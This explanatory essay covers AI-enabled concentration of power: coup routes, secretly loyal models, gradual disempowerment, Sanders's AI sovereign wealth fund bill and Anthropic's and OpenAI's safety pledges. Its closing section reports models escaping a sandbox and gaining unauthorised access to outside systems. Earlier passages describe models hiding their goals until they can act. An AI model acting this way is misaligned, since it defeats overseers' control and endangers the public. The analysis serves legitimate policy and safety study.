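Governments need their citizens' work, taxes and obedience, so citizens have some power even where elections are unfair. If AI removed that need, a small group might be able to take control and keep it. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November post in the research group Forethought's newsletter, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

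### A number built from guesses

The 23% estimate applies only if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who gives the first condition an 80% chance, and the second a 60% chance if the first holds, would put the overall risk at 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23, or about 11%. The other cases aren't all safe, because AI that ignores its controllers' intentions might take power for itself.

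The limit of fewer than 25 people is also very strict. Rule by 500 oligarchs wouldn't count, and neither would a dictatorship in one country if other countries stayed independent. The estimate leaves out many outcomes that most people would consider disastrous.

More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The table shows how the 23% divides if the groups don't overlap.

| Who takes control | Chance | Largest routes |
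|---|---|---|
| A head of government, alone or with others | More than 11.5% | An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI; the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company |
| The leader of an AI company, without a head of government | About 8% | |
| Anyone else | Less than 3.5% | |

The author, who writes as nonplus, gives wide ranges and is open about how uncertain the numbers are. The estimates combine gut judgments with the results of a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut judgments.

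A simplified example shows how such a model works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one country gets far ahead in AI, a 40% chance that its head of government and an AI company then try to seize control, and a 50% chance that nobody stops them. Multiplying these gives this route a 10% chance. If all the other routes add up to 13%, the total is 23%.

| Change to the guesses | This route | Total |
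|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 23% |
| Halve the chance that they try | 5% | 18% |
| Double the chance that they try | 20% | 33% |
| Halve the chance of success on every route | 5% | 11.5% |

Revising a guess that affects only one route changes the total modestly, while revising one shared by all of them, such as how well courts and armies would resist, can halve it. Errors also multiply, so if each of the three guesses could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the true figure for this route could be anywhere from 3% to 34%. Nobody can check the guesses against past cases, because no small group has ever controlled the whole world.

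The estimate is still useful for seeing which assumptions matter and for comparing routes, though even the ranking could easily change. In the example, halving one guess about partnerships between governments and companies would put that route below the 8% estimated for company leaders. Other researchers who take the danger just as seriously worry most about the head of an AI company.

### Why heads of government come first

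nonplus gives company leaders only 8%, mostly because governments are likely to notice a domestic company that gains too much power and are able to stop it. The export order of June 2026, which Anthropic obeyed within hours, supports this. A head of government already commands the army and the police, and can present each step towards more power as an ordinary use of the office.

But 8% is more than a third of the total. A government also can't stop something it hasn't noticed, and officials learned about the new weaknesses in cryptography from the companies that found them. If a company kept its best model to itself while AI research was speeding up, its lead could become very large before anyone in government understood it.

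A partnership would combine the company's models with the state's soldiers and legal authority. It requires a willing company, and companies can refuse, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms in February. Stead and Hobbs call that dispute a warning shot. Competition between developers, which otherwise spreads power, does little to prevent a partnership because a head of government needs only one partner. If five leading companies each had an independent 30% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agreed would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

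An autocrat faces less resistance from courts and opposition parties at home but has to overtake the democracies abroad. That looks difficult now, since Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But the estimate covers the rest of the century, which leaves plenty of time to catch up.

### Rulers who no longer need other people

The reasoning behind these routes comes largely from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. The argument starts from the premise that rulers need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

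Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if 50 officers all obey it, and each has a 95% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Real officers watch one another, so their choices are not fully independent, but a plan that needs many people is still fragile. If 50 copies of one AI model replaced the officers, the copies would probably all make the same choice, so an order with a 95% chance of persuading one copy would have nearly a 95% chance of persuading all of them.

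This also means that a model trained to refuse illegal orders could be a stronger check than human officers, because every copy would refuse. The outcome depends on whom the model obeys when its instructions conflict. Forethought imagines a military that buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, a mistake people could make even if none of them were planning a coup.

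An AI could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve the public. Forethought considers company leaders the most likely source of this danger, because they could use one generation of AI to build the same loyalty into the next. Researchers have shown in experiments that a model can hide its goals until it has a chance to act on them. Such a loyalty would be especially hard to detect if the developer's technology were far ahead of the inspectors'.

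The remaining danger is that only a few people can use the strongest abilities, such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Restricted access to Mythos Preview was a mild form of this, though Anthropic shared the model with dozens of organisations and the purpose was defensive. Forethought calculates that if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain by 2030, a single project could run 1 to 10 billion copies. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a full-time employee, since a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time job takes about 1,750. Together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion full-time employees, all under the same management.

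All this requires AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025. Models have since become superhuman at finding software flaws, but a ruler who wants to do without soldiers also needs robots. In Korinek and colleagues' economic model, humans do all physical work until 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour in 2025 and could eventually cost less than $1, but the 2025 robots could not yet do most human work. Until robots can, the need for human cooperation remains a check on rulers.

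*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a shorter post about the report, argues that someone who seized power in the country with the best AI might then be able to dominate all other countries. This is less certain than seizing power in one country, because other countries have their own armies and would have strong reasons to resist.

### Safeguards and the people who could remove them

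Forethought wants developers to:

- train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or hidden loyalties;
- let several independent groups test whether it does;
- inspect models, training data and code for secret loyalties;
- protect models against theft and tampering, including by the company's own senior executives;
- disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power;
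- share the strongest abilities with several independent institutions.

Forethought recommends that governments make these measures compulsory and give legislatures, as well as the executive, enough technical staff to oversee AI developers. It says armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It advises against merging all frontier development into one national project unless other risks make that necessary.

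Using several suppliers limits the damage from one corrupted model, but perhaps not by enough. If four companies each supplied a quarter of an army's robots, a hidden loyalty in one company's model would affect only that quarter. But coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. To stop a coup, the other three quarters would have to be ready to act, and someone other than the coup's leader would have to be able to order them to.

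Sharing abilities widely also conflicts with the security reasons for restricting them. Forethought's wording suggests a compromise, which is to share them with several independent stakeholders but not with everyone. A court or a parliamentary committee could use the same model as the president's office to look for illegal plans, without making it available to criminals. Giving access to institutions that can overrule the executive probably does more to prevent a coup than giving it to another 50 companies.

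Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. It responds that some, such as limits built into the technology, are hard for one person to remove, and that leaders may never attempt a coup if no clear opportunity appears. It also argues that even powerful people should support the safeguards now, since they don't know who would end up in control. That argument is weak for a sitting president, who is more likely than most to end up in control, but strong for legislators, judges, generals and rival companies. Together they could get the necessary laws passed while they still have the power.

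Local government might offer a different kind of protection. In September 2026, Roger Myerson, an economist concerned about AI replacing middle-class workers, recommended local political institutions as a defence. Locally elected officials have their own voters and can become rivals to a national leader. Local votes were also among the few things that stopped AI companies from building in 2026. Local institutions would be much less useful against a ruler who controlled the police and the money that towns depend on.

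### Losing influence without a coup

Ordinary people could lose their influence without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. People control these systems openly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have a less visible form of control, because a state with sick, uneducated or rebellious citizens has usually been poorer and weaker than its neighbours.

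As AI becomes cheaper or better than people in more roles, managers and officials come under pressure to use it, because those who refuse lose out to competitors who adopt it. A newspaper that keeps its human writers may lose readers to one that produces ten times as many articles, and a ministry that insists on human judgement may fall behind one that decides cases in seconds. Each decision to use AI can be sensible on its own, but together they leave people with less and less work they could withhold.

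This bargaining power could shrink quickly if workers paid a smaller share of taxes. If workers provide $70 of every $100 a government collects, a strike by a tenth of them costs it $7. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and workers provide only $10, the same strike costs $1. The government could still care about the strikers, but it would have much less financial reason to.

The losses also reinforce each other, much as in Zingales's loop, because companies can spend their gains from automation on persuading voters and politicians to allow more of it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could make the loss of human influence effectively irreversible. Owners and presidents might also have to follow the advice of AI systems to stay competitive, which could leave no small group in charge. That outcome would fall outside the 23%.

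Hadshar, who works at Forethought, described a scenario with clear winners in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In it, elections continue, and the candidate who offers the most generous material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else reads and believes. This scenario doesn't require robot soldiers or lawbreaking, so it is easier to imagine in a rich democracy than a coup would be.

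The weak point of the gradual argument is that people can see much of the change coming and object. American voters rejected nearly every data centre proposal that reached the ballot in November 2026, long before AI had replaced most workers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. But competitive pressure doesn't always make governments give way, since they have kept costly rules against child labour and pollution despite foreign competition. The pressure is strongest in military matters, where falling behind could mean defeat.

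### Rival powers and wider access

No country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%, according to 80,000 Hours. Anyone who wanted to control the future would have to overcome rivals with armies and AI of their own. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a possible mild outcome in which competitors soon catch up with the first developer of human-level AI and governments cope. Open-weight models are only a short way behind the leading models, which makes this outcome fairly plausible at the current pace, but less so if AI speeds up AI research.

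Rivalry between states also doesn't protect the people inside them. If five great powers shared the world and four people controlled each, 20 people would control the future. That could meet the definition's threshold of fewer than 25 people without any country conquering another. Fear of a foreign rival could also make citizens more willing to accept a leader with few limits on their power.

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing power by military force is much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest. Steckler writes about AI systems that act on their own, but the objection also fits company leaders fairly well, since they too would have to defeat or win over an existing army. It applies less to a head of government, whose orders the army already follows. Steckler recommends concentrating on poorly controlled AI in the armed forces today,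 which would also reduce some of the more extreme risks.

Wider access to AI could strengthen citizens. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, expects cheap AI agents to let people check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, find that AI helps authoritarian leaders repress people faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption much harder to hide.

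Exposing a corrupt minister achieves little unless voters, judges or colleagues can remove her. Wide access to AI therefore protects working democracies better than it frees people who already live under a dictator. The number of AI agents also matters, since a protest group that can afford to run ten would face a security service that can run a million.

### Votes, shares and oil money

Many people keep political influence without working. Pensioners produce little that a government needs, yet few politicians in a democracy dare to cut their pensions. This is good evidence that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners also have the support of workers, soldiers and officials, who are their children and expect to grow old themselves. If AI did those people's jobs too, votes would have to protect people without that support.

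Shares could also give people an income after automation. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, 55% of national income goes to owners of capital in 2030, so a household with enough shares could live well without a wage. But many households own few or no shares, and owning part of a company doesn't necessarily give people a say in it. At Anthropic, for example, the founders hold a majority of the votes. Shareholders also rely on courts and police to enforce their ownership, so shares would offer little protection against a ruler who controls the courts.

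Oil-rich countries are the closest thing to a real test, because their governments can collect money without much work from most citizens. Norway had long been a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Equatorial Guinea found oil in the 1990s under a dictator, and the money helped him stay in power. The comparison suggests that a windfall tends to strengthen existing institutions, which is encouraging for today's democracies.

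Norway's example is only partly encouraging, because its oil didn't replace its teachers, soldiers or tax inspectors. The state became richer but still needed Norwegians' work, while advanced AI could supply both the money and the labour. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) describes modern democracy as a historical exception that depended on unusual conditions, which may not last. Norway also had time to decide how to share its oil income while its citizens could still strike, resign or refuse to serve. Citizens elsewhere will have the most influence over who owns and controls AI if they settle the question while governments still need them.

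## Public ownership: the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the US government half-owner of every large AI company in the country. A sovereign wealth fund, meaning a state-owned investment fund, would hold the shares and pay out part of their value each year. The bill would spread some of the income from AI, though the first payments would probably be much smaller than the $1,000 a person that Sanders advertises. Its effect on control is harder to predict, because the government could use half the votes in every leading developer to restrain a few powerful companies, but could also gain power over all of them.

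The bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no later action and no cosponsors. In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill because it expires with the current Congress, and President Trump could veto it. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said support would have to start at the grassroots, as it had for his proposed pause on building data centres.

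### Who would hand over shares

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust as training methods improve. Chips count as computing equipment, so the fund would own half of Nvidia's AI business as well as half of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the Treasury could hardly make TSMC in Taiwan or ASML in the Netherlands issue shares to it, so the fund would probably have no stake in two of the tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain.

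The $200 million threshold would matter a great deal to smaller companies, though Anthropic takes in that much in just over a day. Suppose investors value a robotics start-up at $10 billion and it sells $199 million of robots a year. Another $2 million of sales would cost its shareholders $5 billion. The start-up would have good reason to turn customers away, and it couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting in two, because the bill counts companies under common control together.

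Companies that have other businesses besides AI would have 90 days to separate their AI business. Amazon, for example, would have to split its data centres from its online shop. The AI company could not share directors with the shop, lend it money or run joint ventures with it. The telephone company AT&T had almost two years to carry out its break-up in the 1980s, so 90 days looks unrealistic.

Each AI company would then pay the tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, so someone who had owned 10% of the company would own 5%. The fund would get half of each class of shares, including any with extra votes. A company that handed over too few would owe 60% instead of 50%. A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States.

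The tax also applies to every later issue of shares, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Suppose a company worth $200 billion, half of it owned by the fund, sells new shares to raise $20 billion. It must give the fund one free share for every share it sells. Afterwards the company is worth $220 billion. The fund's half is worth $110 billion, the new investors have $20 billion, and the earlier private shareholders have $90 billion, which is $10 billion less than before. The fund therefore gains half the value of any new money raised. Had the bill been law in November, Anthropic's $81.3 billion share sale would have cost its earlier private shareholders about $41 billion. Companies would also owe the tax on shares they give to employees. They would have a strong incentive to borrow instead of issuing shares, which would make them more fragile in a downturn.

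Companies or their shareholders might challenge the Act in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). They would probably argue that the government is seizing property and has to pay for it. Sanders wrote the bill as an excise tax on AI activity, so it relies on Congress's broad power to tax. But a tax that transfers half of a company is so unusual that nobody can be confident how judges would rule.

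### What the fund could pay

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund's value from current share prices. With about 342 million people in the country, the promised payment follows directly:

$7 trillion × 0.05 = $350 billion a year

$350 billion / 342 million = about $1,020 a person

If a half share in the covered businesses is worth $7 trillion, the businesses are worth $14 trillion in total, a little under half of what the US economy produces in a year. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, about a tenth of the $14 trillion, so most of the fund's value would have to come from chips, data centres and the AI parts of the big technology companies.

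The Act authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a cheque. Congress would still have to vote for the money and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead.

Finding the cash would also be difficult, because the act bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would get the same dividend per share. Nvidia's profit is running at about $260 billion a year. If Nvidia paid out all of it and kept nothing for research or new products, the fund would get $130 billion, or about $380 a person.

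| Situation | Average value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| Share values halve in the middle of the year | $5.25 trillion | $262.5 billion | $770 |
| The year after they halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $510 |
| Share values hold, but companies pay dividends of only 1% | $7 trillion | $70 billion | $200 |

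A fall by half is quite possible. The Congressional Research Service notes that American shares were historically expensive in August, and that investment booms in canals, railways and internet companies ended in crashes. The bill itself might also lower share prices, because investors pay less for a company whose directors may put other goals ahead of profit.

Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear any losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it would have no investment to lose. But people who relied on $1,000 a year would lose half of it, possibly in the same recession in which they lost their jobs. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money, and might be more willing to if the public owned half the company.

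The transfer would still make wealth more equal. Each person's part of a $7 trillion fund is about $20,500. Someone who owns $41,000 of shares in the covered companies would lose half of that and so break even. People who own less would gain, including the many who own no shares, while large shareholders would lose heavily. Foreign shareholders would also lose and would get no payments.

Even the full $350 billion is small compared with workers' potential losses. It is about 1% of GDP, while restoring cognitive workers' income in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would take about 9%. The fund would grow if AI companies rose greatly in value, but it would not receive gains that go to other owners. If an insurer replaces its claims handlers with cheap AI agents and keeps the savings, its shareholders get richer and the fund receives nothing from the insurer.

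### Norway, Alaska and Sweden

Supporters often cite Norway's oil fund as a model. It manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each Norwegian (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). That is about 19 times what Sanders's fund would hold for each American. Norway invests its oil money in thousands of companies around the world so that it depends less on oil. An American fund that held only AI companies would make the country depend more on AI. The fund would be worth least after an AI crash, when the government's tax revenue would probably also be low.

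Alaska pays a dividend to every resident from a fund it built with oil revenue. The payment was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, gives the Alaska fund's assets as over $89 billion, which is about $120,000 per resident. That is nearly six times as much per person as the fund Sanders proposes, but Alaska's fund paid about the same dividend, partly because the state's politicians also use its earnings to pay for public services, as Congress could choose to do.

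Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that both governments already owned or controlled the oil. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too, because developers trained their models on books, songs, computer code and conversations that other people produced. This is a good argument for paying the public something, but it does not explain why the right share is half, or why Americans should get all of it when writers everywhere contributed. It is also a better argument for taking shares in companies that develop models than in companies that design chips or build robots.

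A later government can close such a fund. Sweden financed one with taxes on company profits in the 1980s, and conservative legislators ended it in 1991 (The Intercept, 2018). Matt Bruenig's *Social Wealth Fund for America* (People's Policy Project) proposes that the government gradually buy or collect stocks, bonds and real estate for a fund in which every citizen would own one share that nobody can sell. Legislators might find that fund harder to abolish because every voter would hold a share. Under Sanders's bill, the Treasury would hold the whole fund, and citizens would have no individual claim to it.

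### Smaller stakes that companies might offer

AI companies have also proposed public funds, on terms that suit them better. In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a nationally managed Public Wealth Fund. The company called the paper's ideas exploratory and invited comments on them. AI companies would provide part of the initial money, according to Brave New Coin. The fund would invest in AI developers and in other firms that adopt AI, and would pay the returns directly to citizens. This design is safer than Sanders's because it spreads the risk across more kinds of companies. It could also capture some of the gains made by firms that use AI, such as the insurer, as well as those made by the developers that supply them.

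The obvious difficulty is how much the companies would contribute. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested each leading company give 5% of its equity. If every business covered by Sanders's bill did so, the fund would start with $700 billion, and paying out 5% of the fund would give each person about $100. If only Anthropic contributed, the same payout would be about $11 a person.

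Zuckerman suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses. Suppose a strict law would cut a company's value by 20% and has an even chance of passing. The expected loss is 10%. If giving the government a 5% stake lowers that chance to 20%, the expected loss falls to 4%, so the company gives up 5% to save 6%. A 50% stake would not be worth offering, because the company could save at most 10%. Altman met Sanders in June and "was not enthusiastic" about the bill, Sanders told NPR. This doesn't prove that OpenAI is insincere, since a small stake might benefit both the public and the company.

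The Trump administration has also shown interest in public ownership but has not published a plan. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to design a sovereign wealth fund, but none exists (Beecher Local, *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies*, 2026). On June 5, 2026, he said the government might take stakes in AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A day later, Chen's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (2026) described talks with OpenAI that had not produced a final deal. Anthropic was staying out, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The White House had still released no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service.

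The government already holds stakes in Intel, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and several mining and quantum computing companies. If it bought AI shares in the same way, it would have to borrow the money, because it spends more than it collects. Sanders's bill avoids that cost by taking the shares for free. Even small stakes also carry a political risk when a president negotiates them company by company. A company that needs an export licence or a military contract may not feel free to refuse the government a stake, and another may offer shares in the hope of better treatment.

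### Taxing AI and capital instead

A government can use taxes to share the gains from AI without owning a stake in AI companies. OpenAI's paper also proposes moving taxes from labour to capital. Fortune (2026) quotes the paper's suggestions of higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income and lasting profits from AI. Brave New Coin also lists taxes on automated labour.

Such a shift could affect how much work firms automate, as well as who pays the tax. Suppose an employee earns $100,000, on which the employer owes 7.65% in payroll tax, and an AI system could do the job for $105,000. The employee costs the firm $107,650, so it buys the AI system, even though the employee would be cheaper without the tax. Moving the tax to profits or capital gains would save this job, but not one that AI could do for $20,000.

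Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) gives a longer list of nine options, including sovereign wealth funds, a value-added tax, a low annual tax on business wealth, and taxes on computing power or on the tokens that models generate. Anthropic wrote that these were not necessarily its own positions. The findings in Sanders's bill nevertheless say that Anthropic "has proposed" a sovereign wealth fund, which overstates the industry's support.

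A token tax would bring in money even while AI companies make losses, but not much yet. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue is about $108 billion a year at their latest quarterly pace. A 10% tax would raise $10.8 billion, or $32 per American, and users would probably pay part of it through higher prices. Even the two companies' entire revenue would come to only about $315 per American.

A tax on all capital income would have a far larger base. Korinek and colleagues expect capital income of about $13 trillion in 2030 without AI, so an extra tax of less than 3% would raise $350 billion. It would also reach the insurer's shareholders, and its revenue would grow if capital income rose as sharply as in the extreme scenario. This tax seems a better tool for spreading income than Sanders's fund. But it is easier to reverse than the fund, and owners would have the money to lobby against it every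 year.

A tax on profits and dividends from shares are more alike than the debate suggests, because both depend on the company making money. A company that makes no profit pays no profit tax and is unlikely to pay a dividend for long. If a company earns $10 billion, the 21% corporate tax takes $2.1 billion. If the company pays out the rest as dividends, a fund that owns half the company gets $3.95 billion, so the government would collect 60.5% in total. But the fund would also own half of any profits the company keeps and invests, which a tax on this year's profit would miss.

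Anthropic's more recent plan, the June *Policy on the AI Exponential*, makes public ownership conditional on unemployment. It recommends letting existing savings accounts hold stakes in AI companies if unemployment reaches about 5%, and expanding unemployment insurance at 10%. It includes sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing only for unprecedented unemployment. In an essay that month, Amodei also suggested funding a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains (Fortune, 2026).

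Unemployment is a questionable trigger for sharing capital. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 12%, which is closest to Anthropic's middle case, but owners' income is already about 80% higher than it would have been without AI. By the time unemployment reached unprecedented levels, owners would have had years to use their gains politically, and workers would have less bargaining power. Anthropic says that governments should also watch wages and labour's share of income.

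### Who would use the public's votes?

Sanders told NPR that public representation matters more to him than the $1,000. Taxes and small voluntary stakes would leave founders and investors in charge, while his bill would let public representatives reject plans they consider harmful. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast all the fund's votes and choose its representatives on company boards.

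With half the votes, the government could block decisions, and in practice it could have a majority because many private shareholders don't vote. If private shareholders cast 80% of their votes, the government would have 50 of every 90 votes cast, or 56%. The bill also directs the commission to fill as many board seats as its shares allow. At companies where the candidates with the most votes win every seat, the commission could fill the whole board, not the half that Sanders describes. At Anthropic, the founders' company would drop from 50.1% of the votes to about 25%. The trust that can appoint most of Anthropic's board might still prevent the government from controlling it, depending on how judges applied the bill to the trust's powers.

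Board seats would give the public information that regulators often get only when companies choose to report it. Public directors could ask about unreleased models, security and plans for automating research before the company announced anything. They could also question a release beforehand. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* expects the bill to make boards worse and increase favouritism. Public directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The think tank fears that private directors would give in to avoid retaliation, and that companies would use their government connections to win contracts or keep out newcomers. DeHaven adds that a government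 cannot regulate a company neutrally when it owns part of it. These objections are strong, although the government is already far from neutral, as Anthropic found in 2026.

Owning half of every competitor also creates a conflict between the fund's profits and price competition. Suppose a price cut by OpenAI would raise its profit by $5 billion and lower Anthropic's by $8 billion. OpenAI's private shareholders would want the cut, but a fund that owns half of each company would lose $1.5 billion. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors and includes fair competition among its goals. But higher AI prices would also pay for larger cheques, so the commission would always have a reason to tolerate them.

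The greater danger is that a president might capture the commission, though the bill includes protections against this. The president must choose commissioners from lists supplied by the leaders of the House and Senate, the Senate must confirm them, and no more than four may belong to the same party. Commissioners may not own shares in AI companies, and they may not work for one in the two years before they serve or the five years after. The president may dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.

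Those protections are weakest when one party controls both Congress and the White House, since its leaders would then write all seven lists. The bill does not stagger the members' five-year terms, so a president could appoint the whole commission at once. The rule on dismissal may not survive a court challenge. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several agencies with similar protection while their lawsuits continued.

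A captured commission would make some of the routes to seizing power in Forethought's newsletter easier. A head of government who wants to seize control with AI's help now has to find a willing company. If the commission controlled the boards, the president could gain influence over every leading developer by persuading only four commissioners. The bill's five goals don't include civil liberties or limits on government power. One commissioner must have experience in privacy, but another represents public safety or national security. A majority could decide that public safety required the surveillance that Anthropic had refused to allow.

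Sanders's supporters can fairly reply that the present owners are even less accountable, since voters can replace a president and senators but not Anthropic's founders. The bill would replace several private centres of power, which the government can restrain from outside, with one public centre that depends on elections and courts to restrain it. That would be a poor exchange if those institutions are weakening, but a much better one if they are sound.

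Congress could separate income from control by giving the fund nonvoting shares. The public would receive the same dividends, and a regulator with published rules could block dangerous releases, subject to appeal in court. But nonvoting shareholders cannot make a company pay dividends. Congress would have to write a minimum payment into the law, or the founders could keep reinvesting the profits instead of paying them out.

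## Company promises under competition: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

AI companies have no public directors on their boards and still decide largely for themselves when a model is too dangerous to keep training. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI then stopped part of its work twice, for about 25 days in all. Both companies say that a company that stops alone loses ground to competitors.

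### Four questions for a company

Responsible innovation means developing a technology while anticipating its effects, including the people it affects and changing course in response. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten ask innovators to do four things, each of which can become a question for a company:

- **Anticipate effects:** What harm could this do, and did the company look for it before going ahead?
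- **Examine assumptions:** Which of its own beliefs and interests has the company questioned?
- **Include others:** Who outside the company had a say before the decision, especially among those who would bear the harm?
- **Respond:** What did the company change when it learned something unwelcome, and what did that cost it?

The three researchers had tried the framework on a British project that studied cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. The project's scientists wanted to test their equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre high. The water was harmless, but the public funder made them wait while an independent panel asked what the test might lead to and whom they had consulted. The scientists later cancelled the test, partly because of a dispute over a patent application.

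That funder could insist on good answers because it controlled the money. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, most of whom want the next model soon.

### The pause Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment.

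Anthropic (2026) explained the change partly by the limits of its tests. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help make a weapon. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and stronger models were available before it ended. The company also pointed to politicians' shift towards growth and competitiveness. It doubted that any developer could meet the highest requirements alone, and cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

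Competition was another reason Anthropic narrowed its safety pledge. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), the company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

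Anthropic has replaced its old pledge with published safety goals, on which it grades itself, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts appointed by Anthropic must review the reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Time magazine reported that the company still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic was probably ahead when it restricted Mythos Preview in April, but it released stronger models in June. Whether the risk is significant is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic's leaders make that judgement themselves.

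Anthropic examined its assumptions better than most companies, since it publicly admitted that part of its plan had failed. But it questioned whether it could risk stopping, not whether it should be building frontier models at all. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from current chatbots, which criminals have already used for fraud and data theft.

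Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The second conclusion goes too far, because in May 2025 Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards its policy required, at what it calls a reasonable cost. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it was tested in that way.

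### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broke into parts of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone mistakenly gave them an internet connection. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its then-unreleased model Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical.

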